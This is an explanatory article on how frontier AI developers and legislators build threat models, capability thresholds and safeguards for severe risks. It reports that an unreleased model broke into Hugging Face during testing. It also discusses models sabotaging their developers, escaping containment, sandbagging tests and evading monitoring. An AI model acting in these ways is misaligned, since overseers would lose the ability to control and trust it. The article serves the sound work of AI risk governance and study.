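# Threat modelling for dangerous capabilities of frontier AI

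## What a threat model of an AI capability contains

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Their developers publish policies, called *safety frameworks*, on the most severe risks these models could pose. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These frameworks are based on *threat models*. A threat model is an explicit account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and what an AI model would add. Developers use threat models to decide which abilities to test for, at what level of ability they must act, and which protections they need by the time a model reaches that level.

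### From software to abilities

Threat modelling began in computer security. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* defines it as analysing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy. It reduces the work to four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team did the job well enough. A group of practitioners wrote the manifesto in 2020, according to Tufts University, and the questions first appeared in a book by the security engineer Adam Shostack. The methods are older than the manifesto. Shostack's *Some Early Writing on Threat Modeling* traces attack trees, which are diagrams of the different ways to reach a target, to a 1994 textbook by Edward Amoroso. In 1999, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg of Microsoft added STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat such as tampering and denial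 of service. *Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, shows how Microsoft's engineers use the checklist. They draw a program as a diagram of processes, data stores and data flows, then go through it piece by piece.

That method needs a kind of drawing that nobody can make of an AI model. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, point out that developers "grow" a model from data and computing power. Developers fit billions of numbers, called weights, to the data, but this gives them no blueprint for predicting what the model will do.

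The target moves too. In ordinary software security the program is the thing under attack. When the subject is an ability, the thing to protect lies out in the world, a power grid or a city's population, and the AI model is a tool in the attacker's hands or itself the source of the harm. (Thieves may of course go after the model as well, and there the older kind of threat modelling still applies.)

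The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes further difficulties in its survey *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). A frontier model has no fixed use, unlike a nuclear plant, so analysts have to search much more widely for dangers. The knowledge of biology that speeds up drug discovery may also help someone make a weapon, so a developer often cannot patch a dangerous ability the way it would patch a software flaw. Much of the analysis also concerns models that do not exist yet, and analysts have little history from which to estimate failure rates.

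Writers disagree on how broadly to use the term. Touzet and colleagues use "threat modelling" for cases with an adversary who intends harm, and "risk modelling" for the whole field. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organisation that tests AI models, applies "threat model" to any plausible pathway from a frontier system to catastrophe. Developers need the broader sense because some of the dangers they model, such as AI research automation and self-replication, may have no human adversary, unlike attacks with *CBRN* weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) or cyberattacks, where the adversary is obvious. *AI research automation* means AI doing the work of AI researchers and engineers; companies also call this "automated R&D", "ML R&D" or "AI self-improvement". *Self-replication* means a model copying itself to other computers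 and keeping itself running there without human help.

### The construction, from harm to residual risk

An analyst first specifies a harm and its size. Developers don't all use the same figure, but the Frontier Model Forum says their frameworks are meant for severe harm to many people or economic damage of tens of billions of dollars. In its National Risk Register, the UK government classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. Some analysts instead start with something a model does well and work forward to the harm it might lead to. The Forum recommends using both approaches.

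A threat model next describes the actor's skill, money, time and helpers. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) model a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and they count an effort as an attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) combine an actor, a means of harm and a target. In one of their cases, an AI system lets a technical non-expert attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice. These details matter because an AI model that would greatly improve a beginner's chances may not help a state laboratory at all. When the AI model itself is the actor, its resources are the tools and access that its operators have given it.

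The *pathway* is one sequence of steps leading from access to a model to a severe harm. Touzet and colleagues write that a well-formed scenario names the initiating event, the conditions that must already hold, the events that follow in causal order (including human errors), the points where a defence may hold or fail, and the final harm. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that developers break pathways into discrete, measurable steps. An AI model typically matters at only some of these steps, and the rest may depend on materials, facilities, secrecy or luck.

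Published frameworks can give little detail on the causal steps in a threat model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Amazon's framework 10% for its use and publication of risk models. Amazon wrote that its CBRN threshold concerned material help beyond what public research and existing tools provide, but did not set out the steps by which that help would reach anyone. Without those steps, an outsider cannot tell which ability the company should be testing.

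The *bottleneck* is the step in a pathway that currently stops most attempts. Analysts identify it by asking specialists and studying past cases. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) gives the example of experts who believe that novices fail because they lack hands-on laboratory skill. Analysts would then look for a model's ability to make up for that missing skill.

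*Uplift* is how much more an actor can achieve with a model than without it, measured against a stated baseline. METR records that OpenAI compares a model's help to novices in biology and chemistry with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline for CBRN is a world without generative AI. Changing the baseline can turn a large uplift into a small one. The choice of baseline is also relevant to the distinction between *absolute risk*, the whole risk a model poses, and *marginal risk*, the part it adds to what other available models already pose.

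Once a developer has identified the ability, it can set a *capability threshold*, the level at which it says it will act. Google DeepMind derives its thresholds from the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and defines each as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need for such harm. OpenAI keeps a threat model for each danger it tracks and sets two levels. "High" ability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" ability creates a qualitatively new route.

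A *risk threshold* is a level of expected harm, stated as a likelihood and a severity, that is held to be unacceptable. It is closer to what people care about than a capability threshold, but much harder to check. Goemans and colleagues settled for a threshold in words because, in their view, nobody could yet evaluate a numerical one reliably, and a figure would have suggested a rigour that the field did not have. Capability thresholds are therefore used in place of risk thresholds, and they are only as good a substitute as the pathway linking the capability to the harm. Touzet and colleagues argue that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its output.

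No one can directly test whether a model would "significantly help" a criminal, so evaluators have to use a substitute test. Goemans and colleagues turn the ability in the threat model into proxy tasks, such as hacking exercises in a closed environment, and then argue that failure at the tasks implies failure in the real world. The Frontier Model Forum describes three kinds of assessment in use. The least demanding compares a new model's scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe. A bottleneck assessment looks for the one ability that experts think is missing. In a threat simulation, people using the model, or the model alone, work through a long stretch of a harmless imitation of the pathway. When people take part, a control group does the same without the model.

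All of these depend on *elicitation*, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. Testers give the model good tools and careful instructions, and often use a version trained to refuse very little, because a determined user may get round the refusals. If a model does badly when testers have made little effort, that is weak evidence that it lacks the capability. An evaluation can also become *saturated*, meaning that models score so high that it no longer registers improvement, and the developer has to find a harder one.

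The Forum's report acknowledges that a bottleneck assessment can mislead. Experts may have picked the wrong bottleneck, so a model that fails the test could still help in ways nobody measured. Two models that are each too weak alone might together cover the missing steps. Better tools may come out after release and let a model pass a test it once failed. Testing at intervals also assumes that ability will not rise from well below a threshold to well above it between tests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, includes the absence of large, discontinuous jumps among its five core assumptions.

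*Safeguards* are measures that reduce the risk from a capable model, such as filters, access controls, monitoring and protection of the weights against theft. The risk before safeguards is the *inherent risk*, and the risk that remains after them is the *residual risk*. A developer decides whether to release a model by judging the residual risk. It may set out its reasons in a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The judgment can go out of date. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that keeps attacking its own safeguards after release, because many more people are then looking for weaknesses. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the acceptable level, the developer corrects the deployment within a month.

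### A worked pathway

Suppose a pathway has four steps, and someone who attempts it completes them with invented probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5. The product is 0.005, so one attempt in 200 succeeds. An AI model can help at different steps.

| Case | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Attempts that succeed | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5% | – |
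| AI helps with the two hard steps | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3% | 6-fold |
| AI helps with an easy step | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6% | 1.2-fold |

The gains multiply, so doubling the chance of success at the second step and tripling it at the third gives the sixfold rise. An easy step leaves little room for improvement. Even if the model made the first step certain to succeed, the overall chance would only double, whereas the third step has room for a tenfold rise. Developers therefore test models on the hardest step, because a model may be of real help with the first step and hardly change the danger.

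If 100 people try in a year, the expected number of successes without AI is 0.5. If all of them have the model without safeguards, the number rises to 3, which is the inherent risk. If safeguards deny the model to 90 of them, those 90 still succeed 0.5% of the time and contribute 0.45 expected successes. The other 10 succeed 3% of the time and contribute 0.3. The residual risk is therefore 0.75 successes a year, 0.25 more than without the model. Whether that is tolerable depends on the risk threshold. A developer with a threshold of one success a year could release the model with these safeguards but not without them.

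Clymer and colleagues work with a fuller version of the same sum. They write the yearly risk as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts, D the damage done by a success, p(t) the chance of success for someone who invests time t, and f(t) the spread of the time that people are willing to invest. The uplift is R with the safeguarded model minus R with no model. Safeguards enter this version as a cost in time. A user who must spend weeks getting round the filters has less time for everything else, and some give up. That is probably closer to how filters work than the clean split into 90 and 10.

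The four-step example assumes that the steps are independent, so that getting through one doesn't change the chances at the next. Real people differ in skill, and those who manage one hard step are more likely to manage another. In the extreme case, everyone able to do the third step can also do the second. Without AI, 10% of those who reach the two hard steps then get through both, instead of 2%, and 2.5% of attempts succeed. With AI, 7.5% succeed. AI now triples the success rate instead of multiplying it by six, but it adds five successes per 100 attempts instead of two and a half. Ignoring the link between the steps would therefore have overstated the ratio and understated the harm. Getting through one step can also lower the chances at a later one, for instance if haste at the first attracts attention at the second.

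The assumption also fails when people can repeat a step. A step that works one time in ten works at least once in five independent tries about 41% of the time, so it is a bottleneck only for people who cannot try again. People also learn from failed attempts. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, in which an attacker tricks people into giving up passwords. The attacker uses what they learned from the first 100 failed messages to write the 101st, so a calculation that treats each message as independent underestimates the chance of an eventual breach.

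The other assumption is that the number of attempts is fixed. Clymer and colleagues also assume this, and they treat attempts as independent. They concede that some of their assumptions are false, but think developers can make all of them err on the side of caution. If another 100 people try because a helpful model is available, the expected successes rise from 3 to 6 without any change in the model. Strict safeguards could instead deter people from trying. The 10 who keep access are also unlikely to be a random 10. People who can get past a company's filters may well be better at getting past the hard steps too, in which case 0.75 is too low. Some of the 90 may turn to a rival's model, which raises the dispute over marginal risk.

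### From company policies to law

METR introduced safety frameworks as an idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework before the end of the year, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published policies, including those of Meta, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the South Korean firm Naver. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions under which the company would halt development. The companies have since rewritten several of these policies, some more than once.

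In 2025 legislators began to require what companies had been doing voluntarily. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted that September, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework, and to describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. New York's governor signed the similar RAISE Act on December 19, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. In July 2026 Illinois enacted a law that adds annual independent audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the audit and framework duties start only in January 2028.

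The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, asks signatories to define measurable tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2, 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

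The American laws leave the content of a threat model largely to the company that writes it. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the Californian approach as trusting developers, who hold much of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. California's government has begun to doubt that transparency is enough. On November 18, 2026, the Governor of California announced recommendations, not yet law, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under them, the state rather than the companies would set baseline safety standards, and it would require independent testing throughout training,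 development and deployment.

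## Which dangers developers model, and how they choose them

No company can write a threat model for everything that might go wrong, so each chooses a handful of dangers, and these choices overlap a good deal. In its December 2025 comparison of twelve policies, METR found that the most common threat models covered biological weapons, cyber offence and AI research automation. The lists differ beyond these three, and some of the largest developers have since changed theirs.

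### Who covers what

The lists for the four developers at the top of the table come from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (revised April 2026). OpenAI has a second row because it keeps a separate list for regulators in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026). The entries for xAI, Microsoft and Amazon follow METR's comparison of twelve companies, none of which is Chinese.

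| Developer | CBRN | Cyber offence | AI research automation | Self-replication or misalignment | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Chemical and biological only | No | Yes | Yes, as sabotage by a model | No |
| OpenAI, own policy, April 2025 | Chemical and biological; the rest under research | Yes | Yes | Under research | No |
| OpenAI, for regulators, May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Within loss of control | Yes, as loss of control | Yes, exploratory |
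| Google, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, together with AI research automation | Yes, exploratory |
| Meta, April 2026 | Chemical and biological; the rest "emerging" | Yes, including large-scale fraud | Within loss of control | Yes, as loss of control; self-replication "emerging" | No |
| xAI, December 2025 | Yes | Yes | Not named | Yes, as loss of control | Not named |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Yes | Yes | Within advanced autonomy | Partly, as advanced autonomy | Not named |
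| Amazon, December 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named | Not named |

Anthropic treats cyber offence differently from other developers. METR found cyber operations among the dangers listed in an older version of Anthropic's policy, but the four threat models in the February report are known chemical and biological weapons, novel chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI models, and automated research and development. Anthropic still tracks the use of its models in cyberattacks, but through separate threat intelligence research.

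Anthropic uses "sabotage" to mean that a model with wide access inside an organisation, such as an AI company or a government, tampers with its systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic examines eight pathways under this heading, one of which is a model escaping and operating independently. OpenAI treats self-replication as a subject for research, and Meta treats it as an emerging threat to containment. In METR's comparison, only Magic, a small company that builds coding models, treats self-replication as a separate threat model.

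Developers also have different reasons for modelling AI research automation. Meta is concerned that new abilities could appear faster than its staff can test for them, so it places research automation under loss of control. Google thinks it could worsen several risks at once by reducing society's ability to manage them. Anthropic adds that very fast research could upset the balance of power within and between countries even if people stayed in control, and it extends the category to important technical fields besides AI. These reasons affect what a developer should monitor. A company worried about its own testing should track how quickly its evaluations go out of date, but that is a poor measure of the balance of power between states.

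Some other policies in METR's comparison cover more ordinary product risks. Cohere's list includes malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination. NVIDIA's includes persuasion and large-scale unlawful discrimination alongside CBRN and cyber offence. METR notes that both companies emphasise the risks of particular fields of use and do not focus solely on catastrophe.

### Pass-or-fail tests at OpenAI and Meta

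OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. *Plausible*: OpenAI can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI would enable a severe harm.
2. *Measurable*: evaluators can build or adopt tests whose results closely track the potential for that harm.
3. *Severe*: at least one plausible threat model in the area ends in severe harm, as OpenAI defines it.
4. *Net new*: existing tools and resources, for example those of 2021, could not produce the outcome at that scale, at that cost or in the hands of that actor without frontier AI.
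5. *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

The abilities that meet every criterion are OpenAI's *Tracked Categories*: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tests for them at each release the framework covers and prepares safeguards for when a model crosses a threshold. An ability that fails a criterion but could still contribute to severe harm may become a *Research Category*. The five Research Categories are long-range autonomy (carrying out a long plan, such as a cyberattack, without human direction), sandbagging (performing differently in tests than in real use), self-replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI has committed to developing threat models and better tests for these, and to publishing summaries of its findings where feasible.

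A Research Category can still affect a release. When a model reaches one of the upper two levels in any Tracked Category, OpenAI plans to address long-range autonomy, a Research Category, by requiring a report on safeguards against a misaligned model. OpenAI also wants its safeguards to withstand any ability to undermine them that testers have discovered.

OpenAI's treatment of AI self-improvement shows how a developer applies the criteria. In 2025 the company split up its model autonomy category and tracked only the self-improvement part, arguing that a rapid and hard-to-track acceleration in AI abilities was plausible, net new and potentially irremediable, and that it needed its own tests. Long-range autonomy and self-replication became Research Categories because their threat models were not mature enough. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework's lists. OpenAI's *Our updated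 Preparedness Framework* presented the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, while *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, described it as downgrading and excluding key risk areas.

OpenAI acknowledges that it drew partly on Meta's criteria. Meta has four: an outcome must be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. The plausibility criterion has almost the same effect as a separate test of measurability, which Meta does not have, because it requires Meta to be able to define at least one scenario that it can simulate.

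Meta starts its threat modelling by naming a catastrophic outcome that it must strive to prevent. It prefers to start from outcomes because they change less than the abilities of any particular model. Experts then work out threat scenarios, which are causal pathways that might be enough to produce the outcome, and identify the abilities a model would need to contribute to each. Finally, evaluators test for those abilities. One of Meta's outcomes is mass casualties or significant financial loss through fraud and extortion on a very large scale. In the matching scenario, AI takes over work that now limits how many victims a criminal group can handle. Meta then looks for bottlenecks in that work that a model might remove.

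Loss of control does not fit this method well. Meta thinks many of the eventual harms are impossible to foresee, so its "outcomes" in this area are failures of control, in which its staff lose the ability to evaluate a model before release or to monitor it in operation. No one has been harmed at that point, but Meta assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow, because a system beyond control would not always perform as intended. That is a reasonable assumption for planning, but it takes the place of the causal pathway that the framework uses elsewhere.

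Pass-or-fail tests can also exclude slow harms. Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms may not meet its criteria because they unfold gradually or people can partly remedy them, and it leaves those to its other safety processes. Yet one of the emerging risks it wants to study is a gradual loss of human oversight as organisations come to rely on AI and their staff lose the skill to check it. Such a harm could be as large as a sudden one, but it would qualify only if it were irremediable, which people may not discover until late.

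### Weighing at Anthropic, a survey at Google

Anthropic chooses which dangers to model without a fixed threshold. It looks for dangers that are both likely and potentially very damaging, and where AI clearly adds risk beyond what other technologies and background conditions create. It gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or not very damaging in the past, unless there are specific reasons to think AI will change that. It also considers whether work on one danger would help with others, and how much warning people would get. Anthropic keeps the list short because it expects that studying a few risks in depth will produce safeguards that partly carry over to the rest.

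Combining damage and likelihood gives *expected damage*, which is the sum of each potential harm's size multiplied by its probability. Anthropic sometimes makes rough estimates of this kind and at other times reasons informally. Its case for including sabotage uses the same arithmetic. If a global catastrophe had a 2% chance of happening and sabotage by AI models raised this to 3% (both figures are invented), the catastrophe's expected harm would rise by half, even if the sabotage itself killed nobody. Anthropic prioritises forms of sabotage that could cause a proportional increase of about this size or more.

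Anthropic and OpenAI treat uncertainty in nearly opposite ways. OpenAI leaves a danger out of its Tracked Categories if evaluators cannot measure it. Anthropic treats a lack of early warning as a reason to concentrate on prevention, and it keeps novel chemical and biological weapons on its main list while calling that threat model "inherently uncertain". OpenAI's rule ensures that every danger on its main list has a test that can trigger action, but it can exclude a danger merely because nobody has found a good test for it. Anthropic's approach avoids that problem, but weighing several criteria leaves more to judgment, and an outsider would find it hard to show that Anthropic had applied them wrongly.

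Google discloses less than OpenAI about how it chose which dangers to model. Its framework doesn't list selection criteria as OpenAI's does, so readers can't see why it left some dangers out. In the risk identification step, staff start with a wide range of risks and analyse them using internal taxonomies, their own expertise and outside research. They consider what models can do, how models tend to behave and what tools and access they have. From this, Google determined that significant or severe risks were most likely to arise in four domains: CBRN, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and a combined domain of AI research automation and misalignment. It then developed specific scenarios for each. Google includes some dangers that it understands poorly. For example, it calls its work on harmful manipulation exploratory and expects that this work may change substantially.

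### How bad a harm must be

All four companies reserve these policies for extreme harm, but they define it differently. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic and Meta give no figures. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Meta limits its policy to effects that are large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.

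Google doesn't put a number on severe harm either, but in April 2026 it added a lower set of thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. Its main thresholds concern severe harm. So far Google has set the lower levels for CBRN and for AI research automation and misalignment, and it applies safeguards at these levels in proportion to the smaller risk.

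California's Senate Bill 53 sets a much lower threshold. OpenAI summarises it as a material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or loss, from a single incident, though the statute counts serious injuries along with deaths. OpenAI's threshold is at least 20 times higher for people harmed and at least 100 times higher for financial losses. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion would therefore meet California's threshold but not OpenAI's. It would meet Anthropic's only if it also disrupted global systems.

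The words "single incident" exclude some harms as well. If criminals used a model to take $1 billion from a hundred thousand people in separate frauds, the total would reach California's figure, but the frauds probably wouldn't count as a single incident. Meta's outcome for fraud covers this kind of accumulated loss.

One argument for a high bar is based on expected damage. Suppose an accident that kills 100 people has a 5% chance of happening in a year, and a catastrophe that kills 10 million has a one in 100,000 chance. The expected deaths are 5 from the accident and 100 from the catastrophe, so the catastrophe deserves more attention. But this result depends on the catastrophe's probability, and there is no record from which to estimate it. If the true chance were one in 10 million, the catastrophe's expected deaths would fall to one, and the accident would deserve more attention. Anthropic's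 check against history offers some protection against inflated guesses, but it is weakest for dangers that have no history.

OpenAI argues more simply that the most severe risks need attention in proportion to their size, and points out that its other safety measures cover many lesser harms. Under the high bar, a $5 billion attack would not by itself put an ability on the list of those that can hold up a release, but this doesn't mean that the company ignores such an attack.

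### The lists in law

The European Union's Code of Practice names four risks that every signatory to its safety chapter must assess: CBRN, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Signatories must also look for other risks. In its document for regulators, OpenAI describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and interference in elections. Loss of control is the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Google's list already covers all four risks, but the lists that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI chose for themselves omit manipulation.

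California's law has a narrower list. It covers models that give expert-level help with CBRN weapons, carry out cyberattacks or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of their developer or user. The list omits persuasion and the automation of AI research, although a company may need to consider faster research to assess loss of control.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature first passed a bill with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the text close to California's law, so the act should add little to the list of dangers that developers must already model in California.

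### One company, two lists

OpenAI has written two documents to deal with the gap between its own priorities and the law. OpenAI says the Frontier Governance Framework applies relevant parts of its existing approach to specific regulatory obligations. This document is the company's official framework under California's law and the public summary of the framework required by the European code. The Preparedness Framework remains OpenAI's own account of how it manages the most serious risks, and in places it goes beyond what the law requires.

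Both lists include cyber offence, but they categorise some other dangers differently. Self-improvement is its own category in the Preparedness Framework but falls under loss of control in the regulatory framework. Nuclear and radiological weapons are a research category in the Preparedness Framework but belong to the main CBRN category in the regulatory one, though OpenAI still builds safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats. It argues that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

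A legal list can make a company name a danger for which it has no usable threat model. Manipulation, for example, appears only on the regulatory list. OpenAI describes three tiers of ability each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, but for manipulation it says only that its approach is exploratory. It believes that monitoring after release addresses influence operations better than testing a model beforehand. The European code also requires measurable tiers for manipulation, so this part of the document looks unfinished.

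The regulatory document counts harms from about 50 deaths upward, while the Preparedness Framework counts them from thousands. Yet the regulatory document's upper two tiers for CBRN and cyber offence closely follow the wording of the Preparedness Framework's thresholds. If OpenAI had derived those thresholds from the size of the harm, the much lower bar should have changed at least some of them. It seems more likely that the thresholds describe recognisable steps in ability, such as helping a novice make a known weapon, and that the harm figures were set separately.

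A company that keeps two lists can concentrate on the dangers it considers worst and still meet its legal duties. Anthropic similarly uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense in its own policy and handles California's definition in separate compliance documents. But outsiders must then work out which promises are legally binding. California requires developers to follow a published framework, and OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework for that purpose. A promise that appears only in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, such as the promise to halt development at the highest capability level until the company has specified adequate safeguards, seems to fall outside that requirement.

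OpenAI can also rewrite its own list, and it has begun to. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on August 18 that the company no longer thinks the Preparedness Framework fits the systems it is building. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, cites two developments as evidence of growing risks. During testing, one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and there were early signs that another, Astra, might have reached the highest level of cyber ability.

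The break-in involved hacking, which OpenAI tracks, and apparently also a long series of actions without human direction, an ability it had left under research. OpenAI had warned in the 2025 framework that a model with both abilities might get past the barriers and monitoring meant to contain it. The company was still using the old list of categories on September 1, when its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had become the first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

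## The case for thresholds fixed in advance

OpenAI's written policy had required since April 2025 that development halt at the Critical threshold until the company had specified adequate safeguards. The requirement was therefore already in place when OpenAI announced that Astra had reached that threshold. Supporters of capability thresholds want companies to name an ability and commit to a response before any model has the ability, because this leaves less to argue about once the test results are in.

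### Why commit beforehand

A company that waits for test results before deciding what they mean will decide under pressure to release the model. It has already paid for the training run, customers may be expecting the model, and a rival may be about to release one. Delay would certainly hurt the company, while the harm from release is uncertain and would fall mostly on other people. Caution is easier to agree on a year earlier, when nobody knows which model will cross the threshold or how much money will depend on it.

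Such a commitment can still fail. At OpenAI, a panel of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject its advice. A written threshold at least makes it visible when a company backs away from its commitment. OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about violations of its framework, and Meta is developing a reporting protocol that protects staff from retaliation. An employee who thinks the company has released a model too early has a much stronger complaint if they can cite a written rule.

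Named levels also give outsiders something to check. OpenAI launched two models on November 17, 2026, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the company rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement but put GPT-6.2 Sol below that level. A reader can look up the response that goes with a High rating, in this case stronger security, and ask whether OpenAI provided it. Researchers with access to the models can run their own tests and dispute the rating. Outsiders would have less to check if OpenAI had said only that it considered both models safe enough.

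The third benefit is that testers know what to build when a threshold names an actor, a task and a baseline. A phrase like "might help terrorists" is too vague for that. OpenAI also sets in advance the scores on its automated tests, called indicative thresholds, that suggest a model may have reached a capability level. This makes it harder to dismiss an awkward score afterwards. The company starts work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

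### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI classes a model as *High* if it makes existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and as *Critical* if it opens a new one. It requires security controls while it develops a *High* model and safeguards before it releases one. For a *Critical* model, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it plans no release.

The timing differs because the danger arises in different places. If the main worry is misuse by the public, safeguards at release come early enough. A Critical model could do great damage without being released, because someone might steal it, an employee might misuse it, or it might act against its developer's wishes. OpenAI wants its approach at this level to withstand both malicious people and misaligned models.

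OpenAI asks for safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model that is High in cybersecurity, because such a model might also get past its developer's own barriers. It doesn't list the same requirement for a model that is High in AI self-improvement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, tentatively favours adding it. That seems sensible, since a company would use such a model mainly in its own research.

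To decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI first runs the automated tests and sends a report to the Safety Advisory Group. The group can find that the model has or hasn't crossed it, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or attempts by experts to bring out the dangerous ability. The indicative scores inform the finding but don't determine it. OpenAI also uses "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how reliable the tests are.

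OpenAI also had low and medium levels until 2025, when it dropped them because they played no part in running the policy. A level is useful for this purpose only if someone has to do something when a model reaches it.

In the 2025 version, OpenAI had not yet worked out the safeguards for the Critical level, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It seems not to have done so, since its post designating Astra as Critical still linked to the 2025 announcement. The posts from October 7 to November 9 on OpenAI's *Safety* news page do not include a new version. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, still uses the High and Critical levels in the same three categories.

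### Google's early warnings

Version 3.1 of Google's framework has two kinds of threshold. A *Critical Capability Level* is the minimum capability a model would need to make a pathway to severe harm possible, and *Tracked Capability Levels* are set lower. Defining the minimum matters because a developer that waited for a model with every ability useful for causing the harm would act too late.

Before an external release, Google assesses residual risk at both the Tracked and Critical levels, and at the Critical level it adds a safety case. It requires safeguards against misuse only for external releases, but for AI research automation and misalignment it also requires safeguards before high-risk internal uses. Further development depends on the security of the weights, so Google has no general equivalent of OpenAI's requirement for safeguards against misuse during development.

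Google uses *early warning evaluations*, based on its threat scenarios, to test how close a model is to these levels. It gives the model tools and extra computing power to account for the systems people are likely to build around it. Google does a full assessment before the first external release of each new frontier model. It repeats the assessment for later versions only if they are meaningfully more capable in a way that could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk.

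A model could therefore cross a Critical level between two full assessments. To guard against this, Google sets *alert thresholds* slightly below its Critical levels, leaving a *safety buffer*. Suppose, using invented figures, that a score of 70 on some test marks a Critical level, successive models gain 4 points a month, and full assessments take place every three months. A model could gain 12 points between assessments, so the alert threshold should be no higher than 58. If progress doubles to 8 points a month, Google must either lower the alert threshold to 46 or assess models every six weeks. Its framework provides for both kinds of adjustment when progress speeds up.

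When a model sets off an alert, Google assesses how close the model is to the Critical level and draws up a response plan. Most plans centre on safeguards, but if Google judges that the model is far from the level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may instead include changing the alert threshold. This is reasonable when a test has turned out to be too easy, but it also lets a company change the threshold because it is under pressure. The framework doesn't give a figure for any alert threshold, so outsiders may find it hard to tell which reason was behind a change.

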